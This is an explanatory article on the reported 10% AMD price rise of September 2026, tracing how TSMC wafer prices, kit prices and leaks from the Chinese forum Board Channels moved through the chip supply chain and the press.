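# AMD's reported 10% price rise of September 2026 and TSMC's wafer prices

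## Who makes AMD's chips, and how does a price reach the buyer?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors and graphics chips for personal computers, game consoles and data centres. It has no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of chips designed by other companies, produces all of AMD's newer processors and graphics chips. In mid-September 2026 a Chinese trade channel reported that TSMC had told its customers of a 10% price increase, and that AMD had told its own customers of a similar one. AMD had not confirmed this when the press picked up the story. In TechRadar's *AMD GPUs and CPUs could be the next victims*, published on 18 September, Darren Allan described AMD's reported increase as a 10% "price adjustment" across its "entire chip product line".

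The story came out during a shortage of computer memory that the press calls the RAM crisis. The shortage began in late 2025 as manufacturers shifted production towards AI servers, and it pushed memory prices up steeply. The shortage matters for AMD's prices because AMD supplies memory along with its graphics chips.

A chip is sold several times between the factory and the person who uses it, at a different price each time. "AMD raises prices by 10%" could refer to any of several of those prices.

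### What AMD sells

AMD's best-known products are Ryzen processors, which run desktop and notebook PCs, and Radeon graphics chips, which draw the images in games. Its EPYC processors run servers, and its Instinct accelerators are data-centre chips for training and running AI models. AMD also sells chipsets, the motherboard chips that connect the processor to storage and other devices. It designs the main chips for the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles, as well as programmable chips for cars, factories and telecoms equipment.

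AMD now gets most of its revenue from data centres, although press coverage of its prices is mostly about graphics cards. In 2025, data-centre products brought in $16.6 billion of the company's $34.6 billion revenue, and PC and gaming products brought in $14.6 billion, according to AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), a corrected version of part of its annual report. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reported data-centre revenue of $8.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or 64% of the total, up from 47% a year earlier.

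### From wafer to chip

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. AMD is fabless (a "fab" is a chip factory), which means it designs chips and pays a foundry to make them.

The foundry starts from a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and builds the same circuit on it many times over. It charges by the wafer. Each piece of silicon cut from the wafer is a die, and a finished chip holds one die or several. Some dies do not work, and the share that do is the yield. For the fabless company, then, the silicon in one working die costs:

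wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

A large die is expensive because fewer fit on a wafer and each has more area where a defect can occur. Yield also depends on more than the foundry. In its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), AMD attributes low yields to failures in design, process technology, packaging, or some combination of these.

A wafer's price also depends on its process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's nodes have names such as N4, N3 and N2. A lower number means a newer node, with smaller transistors and a more expensive wafer. The industry calls the newest nodes "advanced" and the older ones "mature".

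AMD relies on TSMC for every processor and graphics wafer at 7 nanometres or below. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, makes most of those on older nodes under an agreement that sets prices through 2026. UMC and Samsung make some of AMD's programmable chips. A rise in TSMC's prices would therefore directly affect the cost of nearly all of AMD's best-known products, but not of everything it sells.

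AMD could not quickly move its chips to another manufacturer, because engineers fit each design to one foundry's process and would have to redo much of the work. AMD warns investors that changing manufacturers could delay launches, lower yields and hurt performance. It also says that it has no long-term commitments from some of its manufacturers, that these firms also work for its competitors, and that they could raise their prices "on short notice". These warnings come from the part of the annual report where American companies list what might go wrong. They are good evidence of AMD's exposure, but not that TSMC has actually raised prices on short notice.

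### The route of a graphics card

For a graphics card with a Radeon RX 9070 chip, TSMC makes the wafer and AMD pays the wafer price. Contractors in the Asia-Pacific region then package and test the silicon. Joint ventures between AMD and the Chinese firm Tongfu Microelectronics do most of this work, and AMD pays for it separately. AMD then has a finished graphics chip, but it can't be plugged into a PC yet.

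Companies called board partners buy graphics chips from AMD and sell finished cards. AMD's website lists nine of them, including ASUS, Sapphire, PowerColor and XFX. AMD supplies the chip bundled with the GDDR6 memory that the card uses. The trade calls this bundle a kit and the price partners pay for it the kit price. The partner adds a circuit board, power components and a cooler, and assembles the card.

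Outsiders learn of changes in the kit price mainly through leaks. TrendForce's *AMD Reportedly Raises GPU-GDDR Kit Prices by ~10% for AIB Partners* (2026) is typical. In July the research firm's news desk relayed a Chinese website, which had relied on the trade forum Board Channels, to the effect that AMD had notified Sapphire, ASUS, XFX and Vastarmor of a rise of about 10%. ("AIB", for add-in board, is the industry's abbreviation for a board partner's product.)

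The partner sells the card to a distributor, which holds stock and supplies shops, or sometimes directly to a large retailer. Each adds a margin. The manufacturer announces a suggested retail price at launch, but nobody has to follow it, and the street price, which is what shops actually charge in a given week, can be very different. InternetUA's *AMD готує нове підвищення цін на Radeon через подорожчання пам’яті* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of figures that the reviewers Hardware Unboxed had collected, put the street price of the RX 9070 12% higher in October 2026 than in September. Such a rise can happen without any new suggested price from AMD.

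### Processors and accelerators

A boxed processor takes a shorter route to the buyer, with no board partner or kit involved. AMD has the chip packaged and tested, then sells it to a distributor, which sells it to a shop. AMD's decisions therefore affect the shelf price much more directly. When the Ryzen 7 9850X3D came out in January 2026, TechSpot (2026) gave its suggested American price as $499, $20 above the launch price of the earlier 9800X3D. The memory shortage still affects people who buy a processor, because they need memory to use it, but they pay for that memory separately.

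PC manufacturers buy many Ryzen chips for their own machines, and motherboard makers buy the chipsets, so a price rise on these parts shows up in the price of a laptop or motherboard. These buyers may not pay the full contract price. In its accounts, AMD subtracts from that price the rebates it expects to give PC manufacturers and distributors, and the goods it expects them to return. A company that gives rebates can raise its list price by 10% and return part of the increase to the customers it most wants to keep.

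AI accelerators have practically no shelf price. The buyers are mostly cloud companies and AI developers, which deal with AMD directly or buy the chips inside servers built by another manufacturer. Increasingly, they buy whole racks. With its results for the second quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) announced a partnership to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450 accelerators for the AI company Anthropic in "Helios" racks, cabinet-sized systems that combine AMD's accelerators, processors and networking chips. It also announced a wider deployment of the same racks at Microsoft. The parties negotiate the price for deliveries that may stretch over years.

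Such a price can be hard to work out even from the invoice. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, and in return AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns that right in stages, as it reaches purchase milestones and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. This looks much like a discount paid in shares, and its size depends on AMD's share price.

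### Why a change takes months to travel

When TSMC raises its wafer price, chips made from the more expensive wafers reach AMD months later, because advanced wafers go through hundreds of processing steps, followed by packaging and testing. AMD notes that production cycles have been growing longer as its products become more complex, so demand may have changed between the wafer order and the finished chip. Until the newer chips arrive, AMD sells chips made from wafers it bought at the old price. It values its inventory at roughly what it cost to make, so the increase appears in its reported costs only as it sells the newer chips.

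The next delay depends on how often AMD changes its own prices. AMD sells most of its products by individual purchase order, without long-term supply contracts, so it is fairly free to charge more on the next order. It seems to reprice graphics kits every quarter, according to a translated post from the Chinese trade that Funk (2026) relayed in *AMD Radeon GPU Prices May Spike Again Next Month*. If that is right, a cost increase that comes just after one adjustment may not be passed on for almost three months.

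Companies further down the supply chain also hold stock bought at the earlier price. Board partners have kits and finished cards, distributors have cards and boxed processors, and shops have some of everything. Under its contracts, AMD generally compensates distributors and board partners for unsold stock when it cuts a price. When it raises one, anyone holding stock bought at the lower price may keep selling at the old price for a while, or raise their own price and keep the difference.

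Sellers can raise prices before their own costs rise. TrendForce, citing the website TechPowerUp, noted that retailers and small resellers may raise prices before any more expensive cards arrive, because they expect to pay more for the next batch. AMD could do the same. If AMD did raise its prices within weeks of a notice from TSMC, it probably did so before most of the higher cost had reached it, unless TSMC applied the new price to wafers already in production.

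### What "10%" can mean

The effect of a price rise on the buyer depends on the step where it occurs. In a hypothetical example, a graphics card sells for $600 and costs the board partner $400 to build. That $400 includes $200 for the kit, which consists of a $120 chip and $80 of memory.

If AMD raises the whole kit price by 10%, the partner pays $20 more. If everyone after AMD passes on only that $20, the card's price rises by 3.3%, to $620. If they keep their usual percentage margins instead, the shop price rises by 5%, the same as the partner's cost, to $630. If the 10% applies only to the chip and the memory price doesn't change, the partner pays $12 more, and the shop price rises by 2% in the first case or 3% in the second. The customer would pay $60 more only if the shop price itself rose by 10%.

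The real proportions vary from card to card, and these figures are not estimates for any actual Radeon. But for any card, a percentage increase gets smaller as it moves down the chain, because at each step the part that has become more expensive is combined with other costs that have not changed. This is why TrendForce expected the 10% rise in kit prices in July to raise shop prices by less than 10%. The pattern holds only if nothing else changes. When cards are scarce, shops can charge more, and street prices may then rise by a larger percentage than kit prices did.

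Headlines tend to blur the difference between what board partners pay and what gamers pay. Funk's headline referred to Radeon "GPU prices", but the article made clear that the increase would fall on board partners first. IT之家's *消息称 AMD 拟计划本月再调涨 GPU + D6 显存套料供货成本* (2026) used narrower wording, quoting the trade channel on the "supply cost" of the kit, which board partners pay.

Chip companies also report an average selling price to investors, and readers can mistake an increase in it for a price rise. AMD reported that this average rose 31% for its PC processors in 2025. The average rises when customers choose more expensive models, even if the price of each model stays the same.

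The September report was about what AMD had told its "customers". For a Radeon chip, the customer is normally a board partner; for a boxed Ryzen, a distributor; and for an Instinct accelerator, perhaps a cloud company with its own contract. A single 10% rise across the "entire chip product line" would therefore reach the final buyers of these products in different amounts and at different times.

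## What exactly was reported in September 2026, and on whose word?

The report of price increases by TSMC and AMD began with a single post by Board Channels, a Chinese trade forum also known as ChannelGate. The post, online by 17 September 2026, cited unnamed people in the supply chain.

The fullest account of the post is *AMD全系列芯片涨价10%！显卡、主板、CPU都跑不掉* (2026), the Chinese portal 中华网's copy of an article by the hardware news site MyDrivers. Most readers outside China got a shorter version, usually third- or fourth-hand.

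### From one post to many headlines

Harukaze5719, a self-described Korean PC enthusiast who shares hardware leaks on X, drew attention to the post. Wccftech based its report on Harukaze5719's mention, and TechRadar based its own on Wccftech's. TechRadar listed each of these steps in its article.

Other outlets took the story from different sources. On the Russian site iXBT, Dexter (2026), in *Процессоры Ryzen могут подорожать на 10%*, relayed Wccftech's version on 17 September. 3DM's *AMD计划全线涨价10% 含GPU、CPU甚至主板芯片组* (2026), published the same evening, is a Chinese adaptation of an article on TechPowerUp, an English-language hardware site, so the story had by then gone from Chinese into English and back. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhatnak az AMD chipek a TSMC miatt* (2026), a Hungarian item published a day later, credits Harukaze5719 and ChannelGate. The Ukrainian journalist Кратюк, in *Інсайдер*,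 took the news from The Verge and traced it to ChannelGate's WeChat account.

All of these articles trace back to the same post, so their number adds nothing to the evidence. MyDrivers cited Board Channels rather than another outlet and may have read the original post, which makes its account a useful check on the English versions but not a second source. The Czech journalist Olšan wrote in *Zase dražší hardware* that "further sources" had now confirmed an AMD price rise, but the only source listed under the article is Harukaze5719's post on X.

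Outlets also stated the report with more certainty as it spread. The German journalist Schilling, in *Über alle Produktgruppen hinweg*, kept the doubt in the headline with the word "soll", roughly "is said to". PlayGround.ru's title, *AMD повысит цены на 10% из-за подорожания кремния у TSMC*, has no such qualifier and means "AMD will raise prices by 10% because of rising silicon prices at TSMC". On 21 September, Duprey (2026), in *AMD Is About to Become a Trillion-Dollar Stock*, told investors that "management is raising prices by 10%". Harukaze5719, a PC enthusiast, was also described as an "industry analyst" in Gamereactor's *AMD set to join Nvidia with GPU price hikes this month*, which was about an earlier increase.

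### The claims about TSMC and AMD

Board Channels made several claims at once, and some could be right while others are wrong.

Outlets disagreed about how far along TSMC's price increase was. 中华网 reported that TSMC had already notified customers that its chipmaking quotes would rise by about 10% because its manufacturing costs kept going up. HardverFokusz.hu wrote that TSMC was planning the increase. 3DM wrote that AMD might pass on more of its costs if TSMC charged about 10% more for everything from its new N2 process to some mature ones. Кратюк expected the increase soon and noted that earlier forecasts had put it in 2027. Olšan treated it as something TSMC had already done and connected it with leaks from late June, when *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, 2026) reported rises of 5–10%.

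Board Channels is not well placed to know what TSMC tells AMD, because the people who would see such a notice work at one of those two companies. A company that buys chips from AMD would more likely hear about TSMC's increase from AMD's sales staff, as the reason for AMD's own price rise. If the forum learned of it that way, the post contains one piece of news, AMD's price rise, and AMD's explanation for it, rather than two separate pieces of news. The coverage doesn't show how the forum learned of TSMC's increase.

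The claim about AMD has a slightly clearer origin. 中华网 attributes it to inside information from "upstream manufacturers", who reportedly said AMD had notified several partner customers that it planned to raise the prices it quotes them across its full range of chips. The article adds that board makers were already preparing a response and would very probably raise retail prices too. The retail increase is a prediction about other companies, so it could not have come from AMD's notices.

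AMD's and TSMC's price rises were both reported as "about 10%". If both figures are right and nothing else has changed, AMD would be raising its prices by more than its extra wafer cost, because 10% of a finished chip's price is more than 10% of what AMD pays for the silicon. However, 李's article *台积电代工涨价传导？*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described AMD as passing its higher costs on to customers in full.

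中华网 reported that the increase might take effect in the fourth quarter, which is why TechRadar warned that prices could rise as early as October. That left a three-month window, from 1 October to the end of December, whereas Intel's increase, which 李 mentioned for comparison, was set for 5 October. It was also not clear whether AMD's new price would apply to orders placed in the fourth quarter or to chips delivered in it.

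The outlets also gave different reasons for the increase. Board Channels blamed the cost of manufacturing at TSMC. TechRadar presented the news as the latest blow from the RAM crisis, although a foundry's price for processors and graphics chips is separate from the price of memory. Duprey wrote that investors took the increase as proof that demand was outrunning supply. A company can have more than one reason to raise prices. But the explanation affects what the news meant for AMD, because a rise made possible by strong demand increases its profit, while one that only covers higher costs does not.

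### Were Ryzen processors included?

The accounts differ most on which products the price rise covers, because of how the post was worded. Board Channels referred to AMD's entire chip line, then named AI accelerators, consumer graphics chips and motherboard chipsets, but not processors.

Some outlets relied on the general phrase. TechRadar took it to mean everything, including processors. Olšan wrote that processor prices would rise too, probably even for the old models that use AMD's AM4 socket. Others relied on the list. 李 wrote that Ryzen was not explicitly on it and that a Ryzen increase was possible but unconfirmed. 3DM wrote only that Ryzen prices "may" rise.

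A few articles put processors in the headline and then qualified the claim in the text. 中华网 put CPUs in its headline but acknowledged that AMD's notice did not directly mention them. It argued that the higher cost would reach them sooner or later because TSMC makes AMD's PC processors. Dexter put Ryzen in the headline and opened with an increase on "some CPUs", but ended by noting that nobody had confirmed one for Ryzen. Its list of affected products also has "CPUs for motherboards" where the other accounts have chipsets for motherboards. This looks like a translation error, and it added processors that Board Channels had not listed.

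Gagadget, the site that published Кратюк's article, gave different accounts in different languages. Its Ukrainian, Russian and Polish editions reported that AMD's processor prices would rise by 10%. The English, German, French and Spanish editions reported that AMD was raising the prices of graphics chips and chipsets but not Ryzen processors, at least for now.

The headlines that said Ryzen was exempt went further than the evidence, which only showed that Ryzen wasn't mentioned. 中华网 wrote that the increase is "not limited to" accelerators and graphics chips and extends to "chipsets and other products", which reads like a set of examples rather than a complete list. The headlines that said Ryzen prices would rise followed from the phrase "entire chip line", but people often use phrases like that loosely.

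Ryzen may be missing from the list because the notice was written for motherboard makers, who buy chipsets and graphics chips from AMD but generally not Ryzen processors. AMD would have had no reason to mention Ryzen to them, whatever it had planned for it. Кратюк did write that AMD was informing motherboard makers first of all. This explanation is a guess, though, and it doesn't account for the AI accelerators on the list, which few board makers buy either.

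### What AMD itself had said

AMD did not announce the increase, as 3DM pointed out on 17 September. HardverFokusz.hu noted on 18 September that AMD had not officially confirmed it. 李 advised investors and customers to wait for a company statement. AMD negotiates most of its prices in private and has little to gain from discussing them, so its silence is weak evidence for or against the increase.

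AMD had, however, spoken publicly about costs shortly before. In the week when the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes reported Intel's plan to charge another 10% for PC processors from October, Olšan added in *Další rána pro trh PC* that AMD's prices would rise as well. Olšan based this on AMD's appearance at an investor conference held by the bank Citi. There, Olšan wrote, AMD confirmed that wafers were getting more expensive and that it would pass the higher costs on to buyers. It reportedly also said that it was not raising prices simply to widen its margins. Olšan expected prices to rise most for the newest processors, since they use TSMC's most modern processes. The conference was on Tuesday 8 September, according to the calendar AMD read out in its *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

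AMD had taken a similar position on memory. According to a summary in the investor newsletter Semicon Alpha, AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, spoke at a June event of sharing cost increases with customers rather than using the shortage to charge more.

The evidence for some kind of AMD price rise in autumn 2026 did not depend on an anonymous post, because AMD had more or less told investors to expect one. But Olšan's account of the conference gives no percentage, date or list of products for AMD; those details came from Board Channels.

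The conference remarks make the post easier to believe, but they would also have made it easier to invent. By 17 September anyone who followed the industry knew that AMD's wafer costs were rising, that AMD meant to pass them on and that Intel was about to charge 10% more. Someone could have guessed "10%, in the fourth quarter" from this without seeing any notice. Nothing in particular suggests that this happened, but the post's agreement with the earlier news is weaker evidence than it looks.

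### How investors reacted

AMD's shares barely moved on Friday 18 September. 李 reported that they rose almost 2% before the market opened, were up a little over 1.4% in early trading, and then slipped slightly below the previous day's price. Some of the reaction may have come on Thursday, because TechPowerUp had published the story before trading opened in New York that day, judging by the time on 3DM's translation.

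AMD's shares moved only slightly on Friday, although collecting 10% more for every chip at unchanged cost would have given investors good reason to bid them up sharply. Investors may have doubted the report, been expecting an increase since the Citi conference, or assumed that the extra money would go to TSMC.

On Monday 21 September AMD's shares jumped from $559.82 to $607.97, which took its market value to about $992 billion. Duprey attributed the jump to AMD's reported price rise. That is doubtful, because investors had already been able to read the report for two full trading days. Duprey also cited Hu, who said on AMD's August earnings call that investors should expect growth in both units and average selling prices for server chips. Hu's remark doesn't confirm a 10% increase, because she made it weeks before the Board Channels post and an average selling price can rise without any chip's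 price changing.

### What Board Channels is in a position to know

HardverFokusz.hu describes ChannelGate as a platform that brings together retailers and companies in the supply chain. The Next Web's *AMD is raising Radeon GPU prices by at least 10 percent* calls it a "supply chain source", and TweakTown's *AMD Radeon GPU prices set to increase by 10% in August* calls it a Chinese industry source. A source like this is well placed to learn of a change in the price of a kit, because AMD has to tell every board partner. Purchasing and sales staff at each company then know, and soon the distributors they supply do too. This makes the news hard to keep secret and lets a forum compare accounts from different companies.

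Board Channels' reports from earlier in the summer were narrow claims of this sort, about a product that the forum's members buy. Its July report, which TrendForce relayed, named four board partners that had received AMD's notice. For August it reported an official notice to partners, again about kits. The September claim was much broader, and 中华网 identified the recipients only as "several" partner customers.

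The best-supported part of the September report is that AMD told some board makers in China to expect higher prices for graphics chips and chipsets. The mention of chipsets makes the report slightly more credible. AMD rarely changes chipset prices, as 3DM noted, so someone inventing a story about AMD's prices would be more likely to mention graphics cards or Ryzen.

A board partner knows what reasons AMD's sales staff gave it for the price rise, but these may not be AMD's real reasons. Sales staff give customers the explanation that is easiest to accept, and higher costs are easier to accept than a wish for more profit. HotHardware's *AMD Finally Caves To Memory Shortage With GPU Price Hikes* describes an earlier Board Channels post, which said that AMD expected Radeon cards to return to roughly their usual position against comparable GeForce cards from Nvidia. That may well have been AMD's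 plan, but unless somebody at AMD told the forum so, the claim is an inference from prices that anyone in the trade could have drawn.

The forum is an even weaker source on data-centre chips. Some board partners, including ASUS, also build servers, so one of the forum's contacts could have seen a quote for AI accelerators. But that quote would apply to a server maker's next order, not to what the largest buyers pay under their own contracts. Duprey wrote about the 10% increase alongside AMD's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the last for up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. The accounts of the Board Channels post don't indicate that the new price applied to any of these agreements.

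## What had TSMC told its customers, and from when?

Board Channels attributed AMD's price increase to TSMC's higher prices. Several reporters had already written about TSMC's increase by September 2026, some with sources among TSMC's customers. Most described a rise of 5–10% starting in January 2027. AMD's increase was due earlier, in the last quarter of 2026.

### How the reports developed

TSMC seems to have raised some prices at the start of 2026. In December 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Raise Sub-3nm Prices 3-10% in 2026* (2025) relayed a report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News that TSMC had told clients to expect higher prices for advanced nodes every year from 2026 to 2029, starting on 1 January 2026. The newspaper cited analysts and research firms who expected increases of 3–10% in 2026, depending on the node.

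In June TechNode (2026), a site that covers Chinese technology, cited industry insiders who expected TSMC to raise prices again that year, by up to 15% for 3-nanometre wafers in the second half. Later that month Culpan, who writes a newsletter from Taipei, reported a broader increase, on every node from 7 nanometres down, in *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*. Culpan had heard conflicting figures, mostly between 5% and 10%, and thought the increase might differ between clients, nodes and products. Uko put these nodes' share of TSMC's wafer revenue at 74%, and it was 77% in the second quarter, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

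On 13 July 赵, in *报道：台积电已通知客户，成熟制程2027年1月起涨价、预计涨幅为个位数百分比*, relayed another Economic Daily News story, this time about mature nodes. TSMC had notified several chip designers that it would raise prices for these nodes from January 2027, its first such increase in more than three years. The designers expected a single-digit percentage increase, and TSMC was to settle the final prices in the fourth quarter. TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) gave the same starting date two days later.

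Nikkei Asia, a Japanese business publication, gave the most detailed account on 21 July. As the Reuters reporters Kalia and Shah summarised it, TSMC would raise its base prices by 5–10% at the start of 2027, depending on the customer and product. Prices for 12-, 16- and 28-nanometre chips would go up by as much as 10%. Talks with customers had begun in June and ended in July. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026), also citing Nikkei, added that TSMC had put the increase off until 2027 to give customers time to prepare, and that it would add a surcharge of 10–15% on high-performance chips ordered beyond the volume a customer had committed to.

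According to Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, Nikkei didn't report whether the increase covered the 2-nanometre process. This matters for AMD because its coming EPYC processor, code-named Venice, and its MI450 accelerator both use that process. The Japanese bank Nomura expected prices to rise 5–10% at 2, 3 and 5 nanometres, according to 赵.

Later reports gave higher figures. One in late August put the increase at 10–15% on all nodes. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* described notices to Taiwanese chip designers of increases between 10% and more than 20%, effective in the first quarter of 2027. That range covers TSMC and other foundries together, so it doesn't show that TSMC had doubled its own increase. TrendForce forecast increases of 5–20% across the foundry industry, with the steepest on 8-inch wafers, whereas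 AMD's main products come from 12-inch (300 mm) wafers.

### What TSMC itself said

Nikkei, the Economic Daily News and Culpan all relied on unnamed sources, but they seem to have done their own reporting, unlike the outlets that copied the Board Channels post in September. The three also give similar figures. The named analysts add less evidence than they appear to, because they were making forecasts and may have drawn on the same press reports. J.P. Morgan, for example, expected an increase of 8–10% on advanced nodes in 2027.

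TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the increase. It told Culpan in June that it does not comment on pricing and that its pricing is "strategic, not opportunistic". Culpan took this as a tacit admission, but it looks like a stock reply, because Kalia and Shah received the same sentence a month later in answer to a question about Nikkei's report. TSMC's spokesperson was describing the company's pricing in general, but the headline of Sohail's article has the spokesperson calling "the decision" not opportunistic, as though TSMC had confirmed one.

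The company's executives were more forthcoming. In June the chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that he "would like to" raise prices, and the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told the BBC that he did not rule it out. On the earnings call of 16 July, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC felt freer to charge more now that it was no longer the most profitable chip manufacturer. Wei answered that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five, because its customers could not survive that. He also said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin and joked that he would be happy with 68%, compared with TSMC's 67.7% that quarter.

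Wei was contrasting TSMC with the memory makers, and his answer doesn't rule out a 10% increase. The executives' remarks show that TSMC wanted to charge more, but the reported size and date of the increase come only from unnamed sources.

### How the surcharge works

The surcharge that Nikkei described applies only to wafers beyond the agreed volume. Suppose a customer agreed to buy 100 wafers, now wants 130, and used to pay 100 units of money for each. With a base rise of 10% and a surcharge of 15%, the first 100 wafers cost 110 each and the other 30 cost 125 each. The bill is 14,750 instead of 13,000, an average increase of 13.5%. In general:

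average increase = base rise + surcharge × (extra wafers ÷ all wafers)

The result for this customer depends on where in Nikkei's ranges TSMC sets the two rates:

| Base rise | Surcharge | Increase on the extra 30 wafers | Average increase on all 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 15% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 15% | 20% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 15% | 25% | 13.5% |

This calculation adds the two percentages. If TSMC instead applied the surcharge to the increased price, the highest average would be slightly higher, at 13.8%.

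The bottom row explains the 25% in the headline of Shilov (2026), *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*. A customer would pay 25% more only for its extra wafers, and only at the top of both ranges. The averages may also help explain why later reports gave higher numbers than Nikkei's base range, since a customer that needed many extra wafers could truthfully say its costs were going up by 12% or 13%. TSMC may also have asked for more by August.

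AMD is a likely candidate for the surcharge, because its data-centre sales were growing very fast in 2026 and it may well need more wafers than it reserved. But Nikkei described the surcharge as part of the 2027 prices, so it would not have raised AMD's costs in the autumn of 2026.

A surcharge of this kind encourages customers to commit to large volumes early, but it does not stop them from asking for more than they will need, which also worries TSMC. Wei said on the July call that each customer gives its true forecast, but that the combined total is not accurate. TSMC therefore checks how far along its customers' customers are with their data centres, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

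The payment terms that TechSpot reported in November seem to address the same worry. According to the Chinese site MyDrivers, citing industry sources, TSMC now considers a customer's finances and the progress of its data centres when it allocates capacity. It sets a credit limit for each customer and requires cash for any part of an order above it. Wei's remarks in July make the data-centre claim quite believable. TechSpot connects the stricter terms with large orders for custom AI chips and doesn't name AMD among the affected customers.

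### Why TSMC could charge more

Nikkei's sources attributed the increase to the rising cost of materials, manufacturing equipment and factories abroad. *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the same report, lists the new factories in Arizona, Kumamoto (Japan) and Dresden (Germany).

TSMC's own statements support much of this. The company raised its 2026 budget for factories and equipment to $60–64 billion, from $52–56 billion in January. Wei said the main reason was growing demand, and another was the higher price of equipment. Huang expected the factories abroad to reduce TSMC's gross margin by 2–3 percentage points in their early years and by 3–4 points later. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* covered an earlier report of a price increase of up to 10% for 2026. It noted that a factory for N2 costs more than one for N3, and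 estimated that the increase would earn TSMC about $9 billion more, between a fifth and a quarter of its capital spending in 2025.

Costs are probably only part of the explanation, though. TSMC's gross margin rose by 1.5 points in the second quarter of 2026 despite the drag from its foreign factories, so the company was in no danger of losing money at the old prices. Culpan's sources said senior managers had been telling sales staff since early 2026 to find ways to charge more, because TSMC had seen how much memory makers were earning and wanted a share of the boom.

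Demand for AI chips made that possible. TechNode reported that TSMC could not fill orders for 3-nanometre chips even at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month. On the July call, an analyst said investors assumed demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the real gap was larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big".

Customers also have few alternatives to TSMC. Wei said that switching foundries is hard and that reaching full production with a new one takes about five years. He has an interest in saying so, but J.P. Morgan's analysts also expected Intel, which offers to make chips for other companies, to gain little from TSMC's higher prices, because TSMC would keep its technical lead. Sohail thought that some customers might turn to Samsung's 2-nanometre process.

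Because demand far exceeded supply, TSMC could probably have raised its prices by much more than 10%. Wei said it held back because it needs its customers to stay in business. A foundry also has reason not to push its largest customers toward a second supplier, even if preparing one would take five years.

The increase on mature nodes is harder to explain by scarcity. Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research told the press that TSMC had moved capacity to advanced nodes, which left less for the mature ones. Wei said on 16 July that TSMC was adding mature capacity in the more valuable segments, and that only a few kinds of mature chip were short, mainly power-management chips and sensors for AI data centres. Both may be right about different products. Competitors' prices probably mattered too. 赵 reported that three other Taiwanese foundries, UMC, Powerchip and Vanguard, had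 already raised their prices several times.

### Why AMD's increase came first

In its November article, TechSpot expected the higher wafer prices of January 2027 to affect chip designers' shipments around March or April. If AMD's increase took effect between October and December 2026, it came roughly three to six months before AMD would start selling chips made from the more expensive wafers.

The Board Channels post may have been about this 2027 increase. 3DM's version of the post, which describes a rise of about 10% on everything from N2 to some mature nodes, is nearly what Nikkei had published two months earlier, but without the 2027 date. If the information reached the forum through AMD's sales staff, the date could easily have been lost.

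It is also possible that AMD was already paying more in 2026. TSMC had announced an increase for January 2026, and Culpan wrote in June that the new price rises had "already started rolling out" and would have their effect in the second half of the year. TechNode wrote in July that TSMC had previously raised its prices for advanced nodes such as 3 nanometres. AMD's reported remarks at the Citi conference that wafers were getting more expensive are also consistent with this.

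Nikkei, by contrast, reported that TSMC had delayed the increase until 2027. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* described TSMC's prices as relatively steady until then, although it was comparing them with memory prices, which had risen fivefold. The accounts may describe successive stages of one negotiation. TSMC could have told customers in June to expect higher prices in the second half, as Culpan reported, and then agreed in July to wait. In that case, some customers might have paid the higher prices for a few weeks or never paid them, and only the smaller increase from January 2026 would have been in force when AMD wrote to its partners.

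TSMC's forecast for the third quarter does not show whether it raised wafer prices in the second half of 2026. The company expected its gross margin to fall by 1.7 points, to about 66%, although the start of large-scale 2-nanometre production would by itself lower it by 3–4 points. TSMC therefore expected other factors to add back 1.3–2.3 points. A 5% price increase on all advanced wafers would add about one point, so it could explain part of the difference. But TSMC credited strong demand and greater productivity, which could explain all of it.

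Even if a TSMC increase was already in force, it would not explain everything on Board Channels' list. Motherboard chipsets normally use older nodes, and the reports agree that TSMC's mature-node prices would not rise until January 2027. If AMD's chipsets became more expensive to make in autumn 2026, the reason was probably another foundry's prices or the rising cost of packaging.

AMD may instead have raised its prices ahead of a cost it knew was coming. The timing fits, because if Nikkei is right that the talks ended in July, AMD would have known most of its 2027 wafer prices by September. Culpan reported that TSMC had told clients to build the higher costs into their purchase orders even where the new prices did not yet apply. According to TechSpot, Taiwanese chip designers were trying by November to agree new prices with their customers before April, so that they would not have to absorb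 the extra cost.

Those companies, however, wanted new prices in place by the time their costs rose. AMD's increase would have come months before that, and until spring it would have earned more on chips made from wafers bought at the old price. The gap would be shorter if AMD's new prices applied to fourth-quarter orders for delivery in early 2027. It would also be shorter if TSMC charges the new price on every wafer delivered from January, because it would have started making some of those wafers in the autumn.

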